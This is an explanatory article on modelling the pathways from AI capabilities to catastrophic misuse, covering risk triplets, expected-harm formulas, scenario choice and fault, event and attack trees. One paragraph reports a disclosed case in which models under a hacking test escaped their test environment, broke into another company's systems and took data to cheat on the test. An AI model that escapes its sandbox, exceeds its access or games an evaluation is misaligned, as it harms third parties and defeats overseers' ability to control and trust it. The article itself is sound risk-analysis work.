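# Causal-Pathway Analysis of Catastrophic AI Misuse

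## What a misuse pathway is, and why a capability is not yet a risk

Causal-pathway analysis of catastrophic AI misuse is a branch of risk analysis. The analyst lays out the steps between a capable AI system and a large-scale harm that people cause with its help, and estimates how likely each step is to succeed and how much AI changes that likelihood. Most of the methods come from older fields, above all nuclear safety, security engineering and the study of terrorism. Researchers have applied them to the leading AI systems mostly since 2025, with some official encouragement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model the "systemic" risks of their systems, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out.

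### Misuse, catastrophe and the words for what lies between

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, calls a system general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. It sorts the risks of these systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Misuse is malicious use, in which a person who wants to do harm uses the system for help. Malfunctions include accidents, in which an unreliable system fails someone who meant no harm, and loss of control, in which a system pursues aims that its operators did not intend. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers, likewise covers deliberate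 harm to public safety or national security and excludes accidents.

Real events can be hard to place on either side of that boundary. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test of their hacking skills, models escaped the test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. This was not misuse, because nobody had asked for the break-in. But the same skills would help someone who did want one, and a misuse analysis starts with that person.

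Harm is the damage that results, which analysts usually count in deaths or money. A catastrophe is a harm above a high threshold of severity, which the analyst has to choose and state. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that grades severity from marginal to globally catastrophic. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In this field it is usually a capability of an AI system, such as finding flaws in software.

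A scenario is one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, for example a criminal group that holds a hospital's computers to ransom. A pathway is the ordered series of steps from the hazard to harm within that scenario, and a step is one thing that must succeed for the pathway to continue. The criminal group has to get into the hospital's network, gain enough control to disrupt it, and persuade the hospital to pay. A language model might help a lot with getting into the network but little with persuading the hospital to pay.

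### Risk as a set of triplets

The standard definition of risk in this literature is older than any of the systems it now covers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote mainly with nuclear power in mind. They held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

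R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. (Their "scenario" is broader than the one above because it also includes the course of events.) In a footnote they define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities, {⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩}. A list of terrible things that an AI system might help someone do, however long and accurate, describes a hazard in this sense, and it becomes a statement of risk only when someone adds the probabilities.

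Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to everybody. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, but the risk is small on a large liner because the liner is a better safeguard.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred "probability and consequence". Suppose one scenario has a yearly chance of one in ten and would kill 10 people, while another has a yearly chance of one in a million and would kill a million. Multiplying gives both an expected loss of one death a year, but few governments would treat them alike. An analyst can preserve the difference by ranking the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities from the worst one downwards. This produces a risk curve, which gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. For catastrophic misuse, the part that matters is the high-damage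 end of the curve, which an average doesn't show.

Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to a large American study of reactor safety, that no list of scenarios is ever complete and the dangerous ones may be those nobody has thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest, based on the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. Such evidence accumulates for reactors because they run for years under much the same conditions. It is worth less for AI misuse, because attackers had weaker tools during the years when nothing happened.

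### The form used for misuse

For misuse, Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, break each scenario into four factors. As a single product the equation reads:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The first three factors together give the expected number of successful attacks in a year, which corresponds to p in the triplet, and the fourth is x. The product is therefore an expected value, the kind of measure Kaplan and Garrick distrusted. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering teaching text, presents the expected value as an often-used definition and the set of triplets as the more general one. Murray and colleagues recover much of the information that a single product loses by giving each factor a range of values, drawing from the ranges many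 times by computer, and producing a spread of possible yearly losses. A claim such as "a 10 per cent chance of losses above a given sum" is one point on a risk curve.

The four factors are kept apart because AI can affect each one separately. It may lead people to attack who would not otherwise have tried, or let the same people try more often. It may also make an attempt more likely to work, or a success more damaging. Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts because the first depends on incentives and the second on speed. They first estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline risk, and then for attackers who have it. The difference is the marginal risk, the part that can be attributed to AI.

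### Why a benchmark score measures a hazard

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers and researchers score models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, compare these tests with the usual steps of a risk assessment, which are to identify the hazard, estimate how often it will lead to an event, and estimate the consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard. Running the test gives some information about frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works, but it does not measure consequences. The rest of the frequency analysis concerns the attackers, including whether the tool saves them money and whether they can use it without expertise.

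An invented case shows how wide the gap can be. Ten attackers each make two attempts a year. An attempt has two steps, planning and execution, and a success kills 1,000 people. Without AI, planning succeeds one time in ten, and execution, given a sound plan, one time in 100,000. The expected harm is

10 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.02 deaths a year.

A new model then raises the success rate of planning from one in ten to nine in ten, and benchmark scores for planning rise just as steeply. Expected harm rises to 0.18 deaths a year. The marginal risk is only 0.16 deaths a year, or one extra successful attack in about 6,000 years, because almost every well-planned attempt still fails at execution. If execution succeeded half the time and everything else stayed the same, the model would raise expected harm from 1,000 deaths a year to 9,000. Risk grows ninefold in both cases, but the added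 harm is 50,000 times larger in the second. An analyst could not tell from the benchmark which case is real.

The example should not reassure anyone too quickly. If a success killed a million people, the first world would have a marginal risk of 160 expected deaths a year, which no regulator would accept. The example also assumes that the model does not help with execution and that easier planning attracts no new attackers. If the model also raised the chance of successful execution to one in 1,000, expected harm would reach 18 deaths a year, a hundred times the figure with better planning alone. The claim that a later step will remain a barrier therefore depends on the evidence about that step.

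Evidence from practice suggests the same, though none of it is conclusive. Language models can write fluent fraudulent emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in such emails in the figures for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022, and an industry group recorded a sharp fall after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck (the step that most limits success). They also allow that adoption may have been slow. That explanation has since become more plausible, because Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence by early 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. A capability that adds little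 risk in one year can therefore still be an early sign of risk in later years.

The biological evidence in the CSIS essay is closer to the invented case. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory task, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people could complete multi-stage work in an actual laboratory. The two results are consistent with a pathway in which AI improves the written step but changes the practical one little. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and its models dated from mid-2025.

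How much a capability matters also depends on who has it. According to the CSIS essay, a given harm becomes feasible only when an attacker has enough money, skill, materials, access and people, and AI can supply some of what is missing. A novice may gain several of these from a model and still be far from able to cause the harm, while a well-equipped laboratory may need only one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft says that serious harms usually require a chain of tasks, that a model helps with only some of them, and that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model does.

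Capability tests are still necessary. Touzet and colleagues call their scores inputs to a risk model, not its output, and without them an analyst could not say what AI changes. Murray and colleagues object to how companies use the scores. Frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, so they can trigger precautions without anyone having estimated how much harm is at stake.

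### Threat models and safety cases

Security engineers already do something close to pathway analysis, called threat modelling. Touzet and colleagues define threat modelling as risk modelling in which an adversary intends the harm, and by that definition misuse pathway analysis is one kind of it. Everyday practice in cybersecurity is narrower. An engineer typically starts from one system to defend, works out who might attack it and how, and can stop at a ranked list of weaknesses to fix. A pathway analyst starts from a capability that many attackers might use against many targets, and has to trace the chain all the way to deaths or financial losses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft asks developers first to write "threat profiles", which name the attacker, the chain of tasks, the tasks where the model helps and the resulting harm, and then to estimate the likelihood and impact of each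 profile.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and considers what would defeat it. These steps follow the order of an argument, whereas a pathway follows the order of events. Touzet and colleagues conclude that someone writing a safety case looks for the least evidence that would make the claim credible, and does not need to map every way harm could come about. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find the evidence they are looking for.

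Touzet and colleagues advocate risk modelling themselves, and they overstate the contrast. One safety-case template they discuss, by Goemans and colleagues, breaks the claim that a model cannot assist cyberattacks into scenarios with specific attackers, targets and types of attack, which is how a pathway analysis would begin. The two kinds of document can also inform each other. A developer who claims to have identified and estimated all the main hazards needs support for that claim, and a pathway analysis is the obvious candidate.

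### No record, and an opponent

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are almost no such records for catastrophic misuse of AI. Murray and colleagues note how little data exists on harm traceable to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the baseline rate. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials reveal and "probability" for a degree of belief, so a person can in principle assign a probability to an event that has never occurred. In their example, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. For most steps on a misuse pathway, the probability comes from expert judgement.

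The other difficulty is that attackers, unlike reactor valves, can study a safety report and target what the engineers examined least. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose first hundred attempts fail and who uses those failures to design the next one. An analyst who treats all the attempts as independent, with the same odds of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

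## Choosing scenarios and dividing them into steps

A cyberattacker might be a hobbyist or a state intelligence service, and the target might be a dentist's office or a power grid. No analyst can model every pairing, so the analyst begins by choosing which scenarios to include. An omitted scenario adds nothing to the final estimate unless the analyst adjusts for the omission.

### Attackers, targets and types of attack

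Murray and colleagues build each scenario from an attacker, a target and a type of attack, which they take from published lists so that others can repeat the exercise. They use a five-level scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They suggest taking targets from the official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, which include sectors such as healthcare, transport and finance. The types of attack come from an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Together the lists give 560 combinations, or 112 pairings of target and type of attack for each level of attacker.

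Most of the 560 scenarios are not worth modelling. Murray and colleagues drop the unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that have been common in the past. They then check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help an attacker, including by enabling attacks that nobody could carry out before. Cybersecurity specialists review the choices.

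Choosing scenarios based on past attacks makes it harder to find new kinds of attack, and Murray and colleagues concede that their selection favours familiar ones. Experts had suggested to them that AI could bring together new attackers, new targets and new methods. They argue that their models cover only the next 12 months, when novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk. This is reasonable for ransomware, because criminals tend to repeat what pays, but less convincing for catastrophes. Catastrophes are rare in the historical record, so selecting common events will tend to favour smaller ones.

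The selected scenarios are also only a sample. Someone who models one kind of ransomware attack has to say what share of all ransomware it represents before comparing the result with a limit on total risk. Murray and colleagues wanted a figure for total risk, but found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they gave up some breadth.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that its members typically start with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure. They can identify these outcomes by studying precedents, such as the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, or by holding workshops with specialists. The Forum recommends then writing a detailed scenario for each outcome, with the attacker, the weakness exploited, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. Starting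 with severe outcomes keeps rare disasters in the analysis, but the scenarios can still cover a narrow range of attackers. The Forum notes that its members' safety frameworks mostly address AI help for people with little skill, and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

### Starting from the risk or from the AI system

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, begins by describing what kind of risk is at issue. He uses seven dimensions:

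- intent: whether anyone means to do harm;
- competency: whether the harm comes from an AI system's success or its failure;
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both cause it;
- polarity: whether it involves one AI agent or several;
- linearity: whether causes follow one another in a chain or feed back on each other;
- reach: whether the harm stays with those directly involved or spreads to others;
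- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Chin applies these dimensions to six risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and then maps each from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The dimensions help an analyst choose a method. For instance, a chain of steps suits a linear risk, while a risk full of feedback loops calls for other techniques. Classifying the risks still takes a good deal of judgement. Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved. That is hard to reconcile with an epidemic, whose victims would mostly have had nothing to do with the attack. His maps are also qualitative, whereas Murray and colleagues designed their steps to be easier to estimate.

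*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which the assessor starts by listing the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, the assessor might ask what harm could result from combining skill at writing software, knowledge of hospital computer systems and unsupervised access to the internet. The assessor then traces pathways forwards from the system and backwards from damage to society.

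Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to look beyond the hazards that everyone already talks about. Unlike a list of past attacks, their approach can identify a dangerous combination that no attacker has yet tried. But ten entries under each of the three headings would give 1,000 combinations, even before anyone specifies an attacker or a target. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

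### What counts as a step

Murray and colleagues divide each scenario into steps by working backwards from the harm and asking what had to succeed for it to happen. Engineers do much the same when they draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. The researchers keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step and the model can represent each way AI might help.

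Each step has to be necessary. In the hospital ransomware scenario described earlier, criminals might steal patient records before locking the computers, because the theft strengthens their threat. If they can collect a ransom without the records, the theft does not count as a step. Including it with a probability of 0.5 would wrongly halve the estimated chance of success.

A step also must not count failures that an earlier step already covers. Suppose half of all attempts to take control of the network fail, always because security software blocks them. The probability of success for that step is 0.5. If the analyst then adds "avoid the security software" as a separate step, also at 0.5, the same failures count twice and the combined estimate falls to 0.25. Both mistakes make an attack look less likely than it is, and an analyst has more chances to make them when the chain has many steps.

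Murray and colleagues also avoid steps whose outcome would lead the attacker to take a different route. This makes the model much simpler but somewhat less realistic, since attackers change course when something fails.

### How finely to divide

According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood from only three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. The last probability covers almost everything a security specialist would want to know. Finer steps separate the mechanisms, so an analyst can see which safeguard would reduce the risk most and where more research would help. They are also easier to match with benchmarks, since most benchmarks test a narrow skill.

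But a finer model can also be less accurate. Suppose an expert who has studied many incidents judges that a skilled group gets into a certain kind of network half the time. The analyst divides this step into two alternative routes, each of which works 20 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36.

The expert's broad estimate of 0.5 may have been too high, or it may have included other routes that the expert knew from experience and the analyst left out. Murray and colleagues therefore do not divide a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

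Experts can also picture different attacks when they estimate a narrow step. If one expert estimates the first step with a slow, careful attack in mind and another estimates the second with a fast, noisy one in mind, the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that either of them imagined. Each additional step also adds to the work of collecting estimates.

### The completeness objection

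Analysts can miss routes within a step as well as whole scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category helps only if people can judge how much belongs in it, and psychologists have found that people judge this badly.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a diagram of the reasons why a car fails to start. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter on perceived risk, describes the design and results. The researchers gave the full diagram to 93 college students and gave two smaller groups versions with three of the six named branches removed. They warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Participants then imagined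 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches.

Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the share of the missing branches into "other". Few of the missing failures ended up there:

| Participants | Branches removed | Number of people | Share given to "other" | Share needed to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
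| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Instead, people gave more weight to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 per cent among students in the first of the smaller groups. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures of every kind less likely. This result matters more for misuse, because an expert given an incomplete set of pathways may underestimate the total risk as well as the missing part.

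Expertise seems to make people less insensitive to missing branches, but it does not remove the problem. The professional mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, but their figures suggest a larger difference. With the same three branches removed, mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into "other", while students moved about 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were very small. However, the later *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust fully.

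The experiment's figures for the share needed come from the people who saw the full diagram, not from repair records, so they show that judgements depend on the drawing but not which judgements were right. That dependence still matters to an analyst who shows experts a diagram and asks for probabilities. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An analyst who divides the AI-related steps more finely than the rest could therefore make AI seem more important without adding any evidence.

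Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low figures in "other". People might fail to think of causes that they can't see (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust the diagram too much (credibility). Their results pointed to availability as the broad problem, with ambiguity adding to it in some cases. If so, people need help thinking of the missing causes, and a warning that the list may be incomplete won't help much. The students had already received such a warning.

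A diagram can also include every component but omit how they can fail together. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart.

### Allowing for unknown routes and looking for them

Murray and colleagues mention a standard technical remedy, a "leak" term, which is an extra probability that a step succeeds by some route the model does not contain. For a step with m alternative routes, the formula becomes

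P(success) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ).

In the network example, a leak of about 0.22 would bring the estimate from 0.36 back up to the expert's 0.5. Murray and colleagues accept that the term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple, which amounts to assuming that an attacker can enter a step only by the routes drawn. But including a leak term does not remove the difficulty, because someone has to estimate it, which is the task the students and mechanics did badly. An analyst can calculate the leak from a broad estimate, as in the network example, only with good reason to trust that estimate.

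Analysts can instead search for the missing scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to revise their scenarios as new incident reports and research appear, which helps with routes that somebody has already used. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish the blind spots of an assessment method, which a wider search may uncover, from risks that nobody could have foreseen. For unforeseeable risks, they recommend leaving a generous margin in the estimate.

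*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the search for scenarios a permanent institution. The paper sorts catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The aim is to imagine events in the last group before they happen. The paper particularly seeks to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

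Carpenter and colleagues base their model on a U.S. government terrorism insurance programme, which gives insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks them to estimate their losses. In the AI version, an agency writes a story about a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who set the price of insurance, estimates how likely the event is and what it would cost, while also following real events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes the next one. Carpenter and colleagues want stories in which some earlier action could have prevented the disaster, so each story includes steps where a defender could intervene.

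The mathematics underneath is a standard insurance model. In its simplest form, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. A story with a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a loss of $10 billion would therefore add $20 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues stress that nobody can describe the range of losses without some idea of what could go wrong. Under their assumptions, repeated rounds of stories and estimates give a more complete picture than history alone. The stories must not overlap, however, or the sum will count some losses twice.

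The proposal addresses the failure that Fischhoff and colleagues found by showing estimators the missing branches, but it may also create the opposite error. Slovic and colleagues report that people overestimate causes of death that are vivid and easy to recall. People in their studies judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. They add that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence, and that leaders in recombinant DNA research came to regret raising its hypothetical dangers in public.

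Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, because an underwriter can give an implausible story a very low probability. They also want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, which should stop writers from defending their own stories. But the underwriters still have to read those stories, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to check their reactions against. The process is therefore better suited to finding scenarios than to determining how likely they are.

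### How much to publish

Breaking a pathway into finer steps makes it more useful to both defenders and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers identify the steps that most hold attackers back and concentrate their safeguards on keeping AI from making those steps easier. An attacker could use the same analysis to learn where specialists think AI helps most and which defences they consider weak.

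Authors can limit the danger by describing steps only in general terms. Chin's outline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons goes from a model with relevant capabilities to the release of an agent, and then to mass injury and death. It doesn't specify an agent or a method of making one. Murray and colleagues illustrate their rules with steps as broad as gaining access to a target's systems. Such a general outline adds little to what any attacker already knows, but it is also less useful to defenders.

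*Dark Speculation* makes it harder to choose how much detail to include, because underwriters cannot price a vague story and the story is published at the end of each round. The size of a loss depends mainly on where the event happens, how many people it reaches and what property it damages. The chance that the attack succeeds depends much more on how the attacker carries out each step, which is the information most worth withholding. A published version could partly solve this problem by keeping the details needed to estimate the loss and replacing those about the attacker's methods with a range of probabilities.

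When a developer withholds steps in a pathway, outsiders cannot point out routes the developer has missed. The developer can show the full version to a few trusted reviewers, but a small group is less likely to include someone who would notice a missing route.

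## Fault trees, event trees, attack trees and networks

After listing the steps, an analyst needs to show how they fit together. Some steps must all happen, while others are alternatives, and confusing the two can make an estimate several times too high or too low. Engineers and security specialists have diagrams and checklists for this, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

| Method | Starts from | Question it answers |
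|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Which combinations of causes would produce it? |
| Event tree | A starting event | What could follow, and how likely is each outcome? |
| Bow-tie diagram | An event in the middle of a pathway | What leads to it, what follows from it, and which safeguards lie on each side? |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | How could the attacker reach it, and which way is cheapest or easiest? |
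| Kill chain, ATT&CK | Past attacks | What do attackers have to get done, and how have they done it? |
| Bayesian network | A set of variables | How does knowing one variable change the probability of the others? |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The controls meant to keep a system safe | How could those controls let harm through, even if nothing breaks? |

### Fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the American Minuteman missile, and it later became a standard tool of nuclear safety. The analyst writes one unwanted event at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until someone can estimate the events at the bottom. Symbols called gates join causes to effects. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens. The event above an OR gate happens if at least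 one thing below it does. For independent events the formulas are

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For two events, the OR formula is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Subtracting p₁p₂ avoids double-counting the cases in which both events happen. Reliability engineers often omit this term because it is negligible when each failure has a probability below one in a hundred. Misuse analysts can't omit it, since attackers may succeed at single steps far more often. Without it, two routes that each work 60 per cent of the time would have a combined probability of 1.2 instead of 0.84.

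In a misuse analysis the unwanted event is a successful attack, and the "faults" are the attacker's successes. Take an abstract attack that needs step A, then either B or C, and then D. The probabilities of success are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.4 for D. The tree has an AND gate at the top with three branches, and on the middle branch an OR gate joins B and C. If the attacker can try both B and C, and the two are independent, the OR gate gives

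1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28,

and the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.056.

A fault tree also yields a list of the shortest ways to succeed. Safety engineers call these minimal cut sets. For an attack, a minimal set is a group of steps that is sufficient for the attack if all of them succeed, and that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed. The example has two:

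- {A, B, D}, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04
- {A, C, D}, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

The two sets' probabilities add up to 0.06, not 0.056, because both include the 0.4 per cent of attempts in which all four steps succeed. A and D appear in both sets, so a defender can stop the attack by making either one impossible. Stopping it at the middle steps requires making both B and C impossible. This is easy to see without a list in a tree with four steps, but not in one with hundreds of events. Touzet and colleagues suggest using the minimal sets to decide which parts of a large tree to quantify first.

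Drawing the gates also requires the analyst to be exact about how causes combine. Touzet and colleagues sketch an illustrative fault tree for an AI-assisted disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They list four causes without brackets: an AI system produces convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR the campaign reaches persuadable voters OR a platform's recommendations amplify the content. A reader could take this to mean that amplification alone would destabilise the election, even without fakes. To draw the tree, the analyst would have to decide which causes belong under which gate.

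Fault trees suit parts that fail by chance. They suit attackers less well, because an attacker who finds one route closed can put more effort into another. A basic fault tree also leaves out the order of events. It treats each event as something that either happens or doesn't, and it has only one outcome at the top, so an attempt that got through three steps and failed at the fourth counts the same as one that failed immediately.

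### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree includes those near misses. The analyst starts with an event and asks yes-or-no questions about what happens next, drawing a branch for each answer. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases, without enough safeguards, a model that can run sophisticated phishing schemes. The analyst asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, then whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The branches end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

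For the abstract attack, the starting event is an attempt. Suppose the attacker tries B first and turns to C only if B fails. Multiplying along each branch gives six outcomes:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A fails | 0.500 |
| A succeeds, B and C both fail | 0.360 |
| A and B succeed, D fails | 0.060 |
| A succeeds, B fails, C succeeds, D fails | 0.024 |
| A, B and D succeed | 0.040 |
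| A succeeds, B fails, C and D succeed | 0.016 |

The last two rows add up to 0.056, as before. The tree also shows that 8.4 per cent of attempts reach D and fail there, one and a half times as many as succeed. If these failures still do some damage, the analyst can give their branches a smaller harm. The failures also give defenders evidence, since people may notice an attack that gets that far. Finally, the tree shows that having C as a second option lets only another 1.6 per cent of attempts succeed. C's minimal set has a probability of 2 per cent, but that includes cases where B has already worked.

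The main drawback of an event tree is its size. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 branches, although many stop early. An event tree also runs in one direction. An attacker who fails at D may go back and try C, or wait a month and start again, and the analyst can only show this by adding another copy of the branches. The tree doesn't show why a branch has the probability it has, either. Analysts therefore often combine the two kinds of tree, as Touzet and colleagues describe, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for the chance that each safety system in it fails.

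A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a critical event that the analyst chooses. The fault tree, on the left, shows the event's causes, and the event tree, on the right, shows its consequences. The analyst marks the safeguards on each side. In the abstract case, the critical event could be that the attacker has completed everything except D. The fault tree gives this event a probability of 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. In the event tree, 40 per cent of these cases end in harm.

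A bow-tie is useful when different people are responsible for the two sides. In the hospital ransomware scenario, the critical event might be that criminals control the hospital's network. An AI developer's safeguards and the hospital's own security would then lie on the left, while backups and plans for diverting patients would lie on the right. However, the drawing makes each safeguard look like a separate barrier that has to fail by itself. Criminals who control a network may be able to reach the backups too, so the failure of safeguards on the left can weaken those on the right.

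### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) adapted this kind of diagram for computer security. In its example, the attacker's goal of opening a safe goes at the top, with four alternatives below it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Each alternative becomes a sub-goal with its own branches. Most joins in the tree are ORs, with an AND wherever the attacker needs several things together. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief has to listen and also get the owner to say it aloud.

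Attack trees use the same logic as fault trees, but Schneier gives the items at the bottom other values besides probabilities. He first marks each item possible or impossible and carries the marks upwards, which leaves cutting the safe open and bribing its owner as the only possible attacks in his imaginary example. He then gives each item a cost. The cost of an AND is the sum of its parts, and the cost of an OR is that of its cheapest branch, which an attacker would presumably choose. Analysts can combine values to find, for example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment.

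Analysts can also use attack trees to test a defence before paying for it. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribery. The tree therefore captures substitution, the attacker's switch to another route, provided that the other route is in the tree.

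Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. He concluded that the length of its encryption keys, which people argued about, hardly mattered because an attacker had many easier ways to read a message on the victim's own computer. The same reasoning applies to AI capabilities. If a model gets much better at a difficult branch but another branch is still easier, the easiest attack doesn't change.

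An attack tree depends on knowing the attacker. Schneier points out that a bored graduate student probably won't bribe anyone, while a terrorist may be willing to die, so different attackers would use different parts of the same tree. The values assigned to the tree also change as attacks become easier, and he recommends recalculating when they do. An analyst could fill in the same tree twice, with and without AI, but would still have to find the values.

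Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) decided against attack trees for that reason in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. An attack tree would have required them to pick one network as typical of, say, all small businesses. A single network can't show how differently AI might help attackers against other networks, there is little data about specific set-ups, and experts would have had to estimate an unmanageable number of values. These are good reasons not to draw a tree of one network's machines, but they don't rule out AND and OR gates, which Murray and colleagues went on to use at a more general level.

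### Kill chains and the ATT&CK catalogue

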